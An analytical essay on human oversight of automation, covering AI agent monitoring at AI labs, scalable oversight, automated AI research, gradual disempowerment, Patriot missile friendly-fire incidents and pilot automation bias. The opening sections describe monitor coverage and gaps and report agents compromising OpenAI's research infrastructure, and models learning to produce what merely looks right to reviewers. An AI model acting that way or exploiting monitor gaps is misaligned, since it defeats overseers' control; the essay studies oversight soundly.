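The Atari overseers didn't need to be good at the games, because the researchers had chosen catastrophes that anyone could recognise and prevent at the last moment. They left out mistakes like losing a point in Pong, where the fatal error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Mistakes in many real tasks are similarly hard to catch. If a model writes a 200-page mathematical proof, a reader may need months to find the faulty step, and may still miss it.

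Research on scalable oversight studies how to supervise AI systems when people can't fully check their work. Relying on human feedback alone is risky in that situation, because a model trained on a reviewer's preferences learns to produce what looks right to her. Some proposals have a second model criticise the work, while others have two models argue opposite sides and a person judge the debate. A reviewer who would never find a bug in 5,000 lines of code can confirm one in a minute if a model points to line 212 and gives an input that crashes the program. But if the second model finds nothing, she learns little unless she knows how many bugs it usually misses.

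Researchers can study the problem on a small scale by having a weak model stand in for the human. They train a stronger model on the weak model's flawed answers and measure how much of the performance gap between the two the stronger one recovers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine AI agents working on such methods recovered 97% of the gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%. Researchers can calculate this score only because they know the right answers, which people who can't check a model's work don't have.

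AI companies already rely on models to supervise most of what their agents do. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. The monitor examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system read the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these a week reached a person.

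Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people saw roughly one in every one to two million. The automated monitor can veto each action, while the people reviewing transcripts are out of the loop for actions that have already happened. The arrangement's safety depends mainly on how many dangerous actions both systems miss, which can't be inferred from the number they catch.

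### The research loop

Those 30,000 agents do research and engineering, including work on future models. If AI systems could build their own successors unaided, and those successors could do the same, this would be recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control over AI. Companies have therefore begun to report how much of their research AI already does.

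Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the work of a non-profit that tracks the technology. Epoch listed more than 60 tasks in AI research and rated each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works alone. The upper levels are the ones that matter here:

- **Level 3, "collaborates"**: AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together.
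- **Level 4, "leads"**: AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs.
- **Level 5, "autonomous"**: AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude model "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at level 5.

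Under Epoch's definition, a person asks for the work that Claude "leads" and approves the result, although the word suggests that Claude sets the direction. Suppose a researcher asks Claude why a model got worse at arithmetic after a change to its training data. Claude writes the code, runs 40 experiments and reports that the new data contained mislabelled sums. She reads the report, requests one more test and accepts the conclusion. She is in the loop for the conclusion, though she approved none of the 40 experiments.

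In *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and they decide when to expand, halt or release a system. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every working day of its research staff. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

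Mint describes level 5 as AI working "without a human in the loop". In a debate about weapons, that phrase would mean nobody approves or supervises an individual action. At level 5, it means an AI system could find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, with no person involved. Approving individual actions is different from directing the research. A researcher can choose a question and let Claude run 40 experiments on it without approving each one. An AI system could also choose the question itself but need a technician's permission for every command, in which case the technician would be in the loop for the commands, but nobody would be directing the research.

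The percentages don't measure who directs the research either. Deciding which model to train next may matter more than a thousand code repairs, yet it could count as only one task. Epoch's list has a separate category for deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output with the same list, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. So a company could hand over 90% of its tasks to AI while people kept the most important decisions. It could still lose much of its control if the managers making those decisions simply accepted what the models recommended.

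On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In the terms of the European guidelines, humans were in command, because they decided whether the systems would run at all. Restricting one model had less effect on total work. When OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra model in August, computing power for that class of models fell by 59% the next week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving to other models.

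Both companies measured themselves, and neither method is well established. Mint reported that Anthropic worked from internal records, including workplace chat messages on Slack. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It calls its measurements preliminary.

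Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that evidence on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. Among other problems, METR said Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which was weak evidence of the overall risk, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

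Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw confidential material and could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so full access wouldn't have settled every question. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with the kind of access its own risk assessors have.

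### Keeping the post and losing the influence

People could also lose control of AI without anyone removing them from a loop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI, without any hostile AI, could end in catastrophe as people slowly lose influence over the economy, government and culture. One reason is that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labor. A government that depends on taxes from wages, and on human soldiers and officials, has good reason to keep its citizens content, but that reason weakens if machines do most of the work.

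People could keep their formal positions throughout. Imagine that a bank's directors vote each year on its lending policy. At first their staff write the policy. Ten years later software writes it, forecasts profits and estimates what a rejection would cost. Rival banks have the same kind of software and approve its proposals within a day. No policy takes effect without the directors' approval, so they are as much in the loop as before. But they no longer understand the policy well enough to improve it, and delaying it would lose customers.

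*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this hypothesis and similar gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. That assumption does look weak, because AI needs chip factories, power stations and investors, which all need a reasonably stable society. If millions of people lost their incomes, they might go on strike or vote for parties that would restrict AI, long before they became powerless.

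One possible answer is that these defences weaken along with people's other sources of influence. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't. People can therefore interrupt the process much more easily while the economy still depends on their work. Kulveit and colleagues don't regard the outcome as settled, and they call for more research, international coordination and regulation, all of which depend on people still having enough influence to use them.

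## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: decisions made before the operator's turn

A weapons crew can have the final say after other people have already made most of the decisions that matter. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is a well-documented example. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both batteries had people at the controls, but investigators traced the deaths largely to earlier decisions about software, training, radios and flight routes.

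### A battery and its two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a van from which two people control the firing. Software classifies each object the radar detects as an aircraft or a type of missile, mainly by how it flies. The battery also sends a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries and links them to the Air Force, which controls when they may fire.

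*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes for a Patriot battery. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, so the crew is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew is on the loop. In either mode, an operator can abort the missile in flight.

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States ran briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's computers would have controlled a battle at the edge of space, in a war where commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

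That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. Patriot's apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on the automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this, but it had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

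### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

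The summary doesn't give the battery's mode, so it is unclear whether the crew approved the shot or only failed to veto it. It does say the battery was operating "autonomously", but only in the sense that it was cut off from its headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide according to the inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007).

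The inquiry found several causes that were in place before that minute began. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The cockpit warning didn't cover every such failure, so the aircrew didn't know about it. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the engagement. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. Those codes might not have helped if the fault had disabled the whole IFF unit.

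The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Planners had also written the return route without allowing for the batteries' positions and missile range.

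Training made the crew less likely to question the symbol on their screen. The Army taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of everything in the air.

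The inquiry listed causes and named few of the people responsible, so parts of the second and third columns below are inferences:

| Decision | Who made it | Time before firing |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an automatic mode from Safeguard | Patriot's developers | About 20 years or more |
| Use broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Developers and the officials who accepted the software | Probably years |
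| Install an IFF unit that could fail without a warning | The Tornado's designers and buyers | Probably years |
| Train crews to trust the system and concentrate on ballistic missiles | Army trainers and commanders | Up to 12 years |
| Let batteries fire at apparent anti-radiation missiles in self-defence | Senior commanders | Probably weeks or more |
| Operate the battery before its communications equipment arrived | Army commanders | Probably days or weeks |
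| Set return routes without allowing for the batteries' positions | Airspace planners | Before the flight |
| Fire | The battery's crew | A minute at most |

The loop terms describe only the last row. The crew's decision still mattered, because if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them, and they had been trained not to wait.

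### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired, so they ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, the order added an approval step to an automatic system.

According to Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either didn't know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

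According to Hawley's 2007 study, the software misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. His later account is more detailed, but both describe a warning of a missile that didn't exist.

The new approval step kept a human in the loop, as designed, because nothing fired until a person acted. It still failed, because that person didn't intend to approve a shot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considered unfair.

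### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. But the panel thought the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq there were some 41,000 coalition flights to nine missiles. The share of engagements that are mistakes is

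$$\text{share} = \frac{F f}{F f + H h}$$

where *F* is the number of friendly flights, *f* is the chance that a battery fires because of one of them, *H* is the number of enemy missiles and *h* is the chance that a battery engages each of these. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights make *f* about one in 20,500. That sounds very safe, yet with nine enemy missiles, two of the 11 engagements were mistakes, or 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. A crew that trusted the system without question would have been right nearly every time in the second war, but much less often in the one it was fighting.

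The panel also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that the air-defence systems shared too little information with each other. It recommended giving operators more control over what Patriot does. But more human control wouldn't have prevented every mistake, since in a third incident the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

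Hawley (2007) argued that operators needed far more expertise. Army tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but crews either didn't hear of this or did little about it. Developers assumed that operators would make up for its mistakes, and nobody tested whether they could. The Army's investigators concluded that crews with so little training shouldn't be operating such a deadly weapon.

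American law and policy had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but according to Hawley, nobody had clearly defined the phrase. He wrote in 2017 that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He regarded a system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in effect, whatever its official mode.

### An F-16 pilot in the rain

Responsibility is just as spread out when a pilot drops a bomb herself. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the debate over "meaningful human control" has ignored how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. An earlier version of her argument, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. It describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with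 satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

1. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander examine and approve the target before take-off. Staff also estimate the harm to civilians and recommend a weapon.
2. The pilot receives the coordinates, a description of the compound, the aim points and the weather forecast.
3. She flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target. Through the cloud, she will probably never see it.
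4. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and she presses the switch.
5. The bomb steers itself to the coordinates.

The pilot is in the loop in the strictest sense, because no bomb falls until she presses the switch. But she doesn't gather intelligence on the target or assess whether the attack is lawful at any point during the flight. Article 36, a campaign group, says that pressing a button when a computer prompts you, without understanding the situation, isn't human control in any substantive sense. Others would reply that she understands enough, because she knows which target she is attacking and what the bomb should do. Ekelhof thinks both sides may be asking the wrong question. She would ask how the whole military organisation controls its targeting decisions, an arrangement she calls "distributed control".

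The Tornado case differs from her example of the F-16 mission, whose planners chose one compound and checked it. The people who set Patriot's criteria chose a class of flight paths, long before the Tornado flew one of them. Control was spread over many people in both cases, but no one outside the Patriot crew had considered whether to shoot at that particular aircraft. Pointing to human decisions at an earlier stage therefore isn't enough, because it also matters how specific those decisions were.

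### Setting the threshold in advance

Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, wants more of the judgment to happen at the design stage. In his example, soldiers have heard that a white van may be carrying explosives, and when they see one, they have to judge from its movements and surroundings whether it is a threat. They could attack a harmless van or let a dangerous one through, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Santoro argues that commanders should decide beforehand how to balance the two, because the decision depends on doctrine, law and political responsibility.

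A simple model shows what they would be settling. If *p* is the chance that the van is a threat, attacking does less expected harm than waiting when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

where *C*_f is the harm of attacking a harmless van and *C*_m is the harm of missing a dangerous one. If commanders consider the first mistake nine times as bad as the second, soldiers should attack only when they are more than 90% sure. If they consider them equally bad, 50% is enough. Left to themselves, two frightened soldiers with the same evidence might use very different thresholds.

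Santoro would keep people involved while the system runs, but mainly to watch for signs that it is failing as a whole, such as a sudden change in the kinds of targets it selects. He doesn't want the main safeguard to be a stressed operator overruling individual decisions. If someone had been watching Patriot this way, the Tornado shootdown might have prompted a change to the software's criteria, but only after two people had died. Another Modern War Institute article, *What is meaningful human control anyway*, emphasises an intermediate point of control, the commander's decision to use an autonomous weapon for a particular operation.

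Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen reach a similar conclusion about operators by a different route. In Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), they object that policymakers use "on the loop" to move people further away from the systems they supervise. They make seven points:

- The loop includes all the sensors, data and software, and no single person understands it all.
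- Hardly anyone can examine code while it is running.
- People get bored when they watch a machine that rarely needs them.
- Many systems act too fast for anyone to challenge them.
- Network delays and missing information make remote supervision worse.
- The "human" usually comes from a narrow group that may not represent the people affected.
- Automation wears away the skills that a supervisor needs.

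The first point is too broad, because a driver can brake without understanding the engine. The fourth applies much better to Patriot under missile attack than to a bank's weekly review of loans. The loop terms can't express the question raised by the sixth, since a benefits office could have a human in the loop for every decision without employing anyone who had ever claimed benefits.

Leins and Kaspersen would first ask whether automation is suitable, lawful and ethical for the problem, and would involve experts from several fields throughout a system's life. The loop terms apply only after someone has answered yes to that first question.

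### Justification before adoption

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, turns the same question into a procedure. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that require or recommend human oversight when governments use algorithms, for example to advise judges on releasing defendants before trial. He found that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt bad algorithms.

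Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages:

1. An agency explains in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. It must show with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that any planned human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, doesn't suit the decision or isn't trustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a person checking every case.
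2. The agency publishes this justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

The first stage would have posed a serious problem for Patriot, because nobody had evidence that crews could catch the software's mistakes. Requiring that evidence might have led the Army to test the crews years before the war.

A written justification can also become a formality. Patriot's developers prepared new software after the shootdowns, but crews testing it in 2006 still had many of the same problems, including simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. According to Hawley (2007), the request to release the software nevertheless contained the usual assurance that all was well and mostly left out the human problems. An agency that writes its own justification has an incentive to be optimistic, so a lot depends on the reviewers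 in the second stage. Public review would be harder for weapons than for the courts and welfare offices Green has in mind, because much of the evidence, including the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot, is classified.

The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons resembles Green's first stage. But a new system like Patriot would probably not need that review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases against missile attacks.

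Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that human overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and suggests designing their jobs on that assumption. Laux distinguishes overseers who can change a decision as it is made from those who review it later and can only correct it. At the bank, the clerk who releases payments is in the first group, and an auditor who examines a sample each month is in the second. Other reviewers can check the auditor. Laux borrows six principles from democratic government: overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide together, while institutions should have limited powers, answer to courts and the public, and work openly.

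Layers of review are most useful when someone can still undo the harm. An auditor can refund a wrongly blocked customer, but the Tornado's crew were dead, so later review could at best protect other crews, and even that isn't certain. Commanders introduced the standby order as a correction after the first shootdown, quickly and in the middle of a war, and it contributed to the second.

### When the person knows something the system doesn't

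Design and review deal with situations that people have thought of. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle" because it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, so it leaves them to the operator. Green similarly argues that an algorithm applies rules someone wrote earlier, while a good judge or social worker can respond to a case those rules don't cover. He therefore wants to keep human judgment but stop treating it as a cure for a bad algorithm.

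Leins and Kaspersen's own example also supports keeping a person involved. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet air defence forces, received warnings of a nuclear attack. They were a false alarm that no designer had foreseen. Petrov knew how the system could go wrong, decided that it was malfunctioning and so helped to avert a possible nuclear war.

Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a single operator under great pressure is unlikely to do better. This is a good argument when the operator has only the information the software has. Petrov knew more about the system's limits than it could show on a screen, and he had 30 minutes by Leins and Kaspersen's account. The Patriot crew had a minute at most and no direct link to headquarters. With a working link, they might have learned that a British aircraft was returning, which the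 software had no way to detect.

An operator needs both time and information from outside the system, and commanders can't always provide the time. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, and Hawley thought the rule took Patriot "out of the fight". Fortunately, there were no more Iraqi ballistic missiles to shoot down.

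The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. Hawley thought this was not enough, because the courses were hardly any longer and crews still changed jobs before they had mastered the work. He wanted them to practise on difficult cases until they learned when to trust the software and when to doubt it. He still wanted to keep the automatic mode, since a crew facing many missiles at once couldn't approve each shot in time.

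## Flight-planning experiments: what changes when the computer proposes first

Hawley called Patriot's software "brittle", and Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) used the same word for airline flight-planning software in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. Designers can't foresee every situation, so they usually keep a person "in the loop" as a "safety valve" to make the final decision. Smith and his colleagues wanted to know how well this works when the software makes a suggestion first.

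*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an experiment with 30 airline pilots. Each had to reroute an aircraft around bad weather shortly after take-off, a common task for pilots. They had to weigh safety against fuel, arrival time and passenger comfort, using a forecast that might be wrong. They had about an hour and a half for four such problems, while the Patriot crew had a minute.

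### Three versions of one tool

The researchers built a planning tool with a weather map on one screen and the details of the flight on another. A pilot could switch between the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead, and compare up to four routes. The tool came in three versions, which differed in who came up with the routes:

| Version | The pilot's part | The computer's part |
|---|---|---|
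| Sketching | Draws a route on the map, one navigation point at a time | Works out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for that route |
| Constraints | Sets limits on turbulence and rain and asks for a route, or sketches one | Also finds the shortest route within the limits |
| Automatic | Accepts the computer's route, asks for another or sketches one | Also proposes a route, unasked, as soon as it detects a problem with the original one |

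The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. They thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow their reasoning as well as record their choices.

All three versions put a human in the loop, because the pilot always chose the route. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels separate them a little better. Sketching is closest to level 1, since the pilot devises every route himself, though the computer does the calculations. The other two are both at level 4, where the computer suggests one alternative, so the scale doesn't distinguish a pilot who asks for a suggestion from one who finds it on his screen before he has looked at the weather.

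### Two storms where the computer's route was sound

In the first problem, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went round it to the north, but they left different amounts of room. The computer's route saved fuel by passing fairly close to the storms. In each of the two versions where the computer could generate routes, nine of the ten pilots took it. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose it, and six stayed further north. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 250 experiments. All these northern routes were reasonable, but the tool had clearly affected how much risk the pilots took with the forecast.

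On the second problem, pilots did better with the computer's help. Between Oakland and Joliet, the storms looked smaller to the south, but that side had a headwind. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had never opened the wind map. Nine pilots with the constraints version and all ten with the automatic version went north. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder later summarised the research similarly, saying that the tool made users better on average at finding fuel-efficient routes but made some users worse when it reached its limits.

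### A route between two thunderstorms

The researchers chose the third problem, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer handled it badly. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, and some rose to 43,000 feet, well above the aircraft's 33,000-foot limit. The computer treated the forecast as certain. When told to avoid all turbulence and rain, it found a route to the east that passed between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two might have merged. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the computer found a better route to the west.

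The automatic version used the strict limits, so it proposed the eastern route. Pilots with the constraints version got one route or the other depending on the limits they set. The last column below counts pilots who worked out routes in more than one general direction, such as east and west of the storms:

| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Explored more than one direction in detail |
|---|---|---|
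| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same pilots, emphasises that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. Four pilots accepted it with the automatic version, compared with one with the sketching version. If the two versions were equally safe, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 30% of experiments with ten pilots in each group. Layton and colleagues gave no significance test for these counts. The automatic and constraints versions differed by only one pilot, so the experiment can't show that an unrequested proposal is worse than one the pilot requests.

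The first problem is therefore much better evidence that a computer's route changes what pilots choose. The third suggests that the change can be dangerous but doesn't establish how often. The researchers also ran the experiment with 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and monitor flights from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes that work. Smith and colleagues concluded in 1997, from the results for both pilots and dispatchers, that an early suggestion can significantly affect how people assess a situation and judge the alternatives.

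### Why pilots accepted the poor route

Most of the pilots with the automatic version worked out at least one alternative to the eastern route, and their spoken comments point to more specific causes than automation bias, the obvious explanation. Layton and his colleagues considered the similar label "overreliance" too shallow because it doesn't explain what the pilots did.

**Anchoring** is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or option one sees. Several pilots with the automatic version started from the eastern route, then sketched or requested a western one. They rejected the western route because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes towards the end. They then went back to the eastern route because they had no other alternative in mind, though they hadn't shown that it was better. One of them said after the session that he would have preferred the western route. This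 looks like anchoring, but the experiment can't distinguish a pull towards the first option from a habit of stopping the search too soon.

**A narrower search** means that people consider fewer alternatives once they have an acceptable one. This happened in the first problem, where six of the ten sketchers worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one in ten in each of the other versions. But it can't explain the results of the third problem, where pilots with the automatic version explored more directions than the sketchers. A person can look at both routes and still choose the wrong one, so counting the alternatives someone opened on screen is a poor test of whether the proposal influenced them.

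**Reading the evidence in the light of the proposal** fits both problems better. In the first, a pilot sketching his own route had to build it leg by leg. At one navigation point north-west of the storms, he could turn towards Chicago or continue east, and he had to zoom in on the map to decide. In the closer view he could see that the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storms, which led him to ask what would happen if they moved. Most pilots who received a finished route looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the storms and accepted it. They had the same weather data but no particular reason to examine that point.

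In the third problem, pilots with the automatic version counted the predicted turbulence against the western route but showed no sign of considering how uncertain the weather was around the eastern one. One of them compared the proposal with the original route for fuel and time before looking at any weather information.

When the researchers designed the first problem, they didn't predict that sketchers would leave extra room in case the forecast was wrong. They realised afterwards that they had overlooked the uncertainty, much as the pilots with the automatic version had.

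Sketching did not guarantee a good route either. The sketcher who chose the eastern route picked one navigation point at a time, and turned east at the start because the eastern point was further from a storm than the alternative. He completed the route without ever comparing going east with going west. Another sketcher flew all the way round the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have needed. Layton and his colleagues concluded that it is "too simplistic" to advise designers to limit automation so that people stay involved.

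The loop terms record only that the pilot made the final choice, which was true of all 30 pilots. They leave out where the routes came from and whether the pilot studied the weather before or after he saw a proposal. Judging by the first problem, at least, that made a large difference to the route he chose.

### How often the proposal can be wrong

Whether a tool should propose routes depends on how often its proposals are poor and how bad the results are. The second and third problems allow a rough calculation. In the second, the automatic version prevented four inefficient choices among ten pilots. In the third, it was associated with three extra risky ones. If *q* is the share of problems in which the proposal is poor, and a risky choice is *k* times as bad as an inefficient one, the proposals do more harm than good when

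$$q > \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.3k}$$

If flying between two severe storms is ten times as bad as arriving eight minutes late, the airline can tolerate poor proposals in almost 12% of problems. If it is 100 times as bad, the limit is about 1.3%, so a tool that was right 98% of the time would still do more harm than good. The figures 0.4 and 0.3 are very uncertain because there were so few pilots, but the result depends mainly on *k*. An airline that tested the tool only on ordinary storms would find that it saved fuel but would learn nothing about the risky choices.

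### Changing what the pilot sees

One remedy Layton and his colleagues suggested was for the computer to show the best route in each general direction, such as one north of the storm and one south. The pilot would then have to look at the weather to choose between them. They also suggested a warning when a proposed route passes close to a developing storm, or a program that wouldn't propose such a route at all. Another idea was for flight crews and dispatchers to check each other's routes.

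The experiment didn't test these suggestions for later designs. The researchers recognised that, under the first suggestion, a pilot might concentrate on the two routes he was offered and miss a better third one, or fail to notice that a proposal was poor. The designer would also decide which directions counted as different enough to show.

The timing of the advice could change too. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a developer record her own view before she sees a coding agent's recommendation. This would suit pilots as well, but in an emergency they may have little time for it. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two kinds of support for pilots. In the first, the system recommends a decision and the pilot reasons backwards from it to check it. In the second, the system helps him evaluate his surroundings throughout the flight, even when nothing is wrong, so that he can reason forwards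 to his own decision. It makes no recommendation, to avoid biasing him, but the system's designers still influence him when they choose which information to show.

The fourth problem in the 1994 experiment shows why pilots also need to be able to create their own options. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, an isolated storm near Dallas was drifting north-east. Passing north of it saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel. Ten pilots thought the southern route was worth the extra fuel, 17 went north and three kept to the original route. Layton and colleagues didn't consider any of these choices wrong, because pilots can reasonably differ about how much extra time and fuel to use for safety. The computer proposed the northern route. A tool that offered only that route would have made the trade-off for pilots without showing them that another choice was reasonable.

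### Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

A computer can influence a decision without proposing one. American courts use risk assessments, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. A judge who receives a high score still decides whether to release the defendant. In 2019 Ben Green, who later proposed institutional oversight based on his survey of oversight policies, and the computer scientist Yiling Chen published experiments on how people use these scores.

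In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people treat black and white defendants differently when given a risk score. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. When the defendant was black rather than white, participants were 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the software did, and 21.5% less likely to predict a lower one. At that rate, participants who raised the score for 20 of every 100 white defendants would raise it for about 27 of every 100 black defendants. Even software that scored both groups fairly could therefore contribute to unfair decisions, depending on when people departed from its scores.

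A second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), added lending decisions and compared several ways of presenting the score and organising the task. The researchers judged the results by accuracy, reliability and fairness. How they presented the score influenced participants, who still used it in biased ways. Seeing a score also made participants more averse to risk, according to *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a talk on the experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

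That last result differs from the pilots' case. A pilot who accepts a poor route has adopted the computer's choice, but someone who becomes more cautious after seeing a score may reach a decision the software never proposed. The score draws attention to the danger of releasing the defendant, and the person may then give less weight to other considerations, such as the harm of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble.

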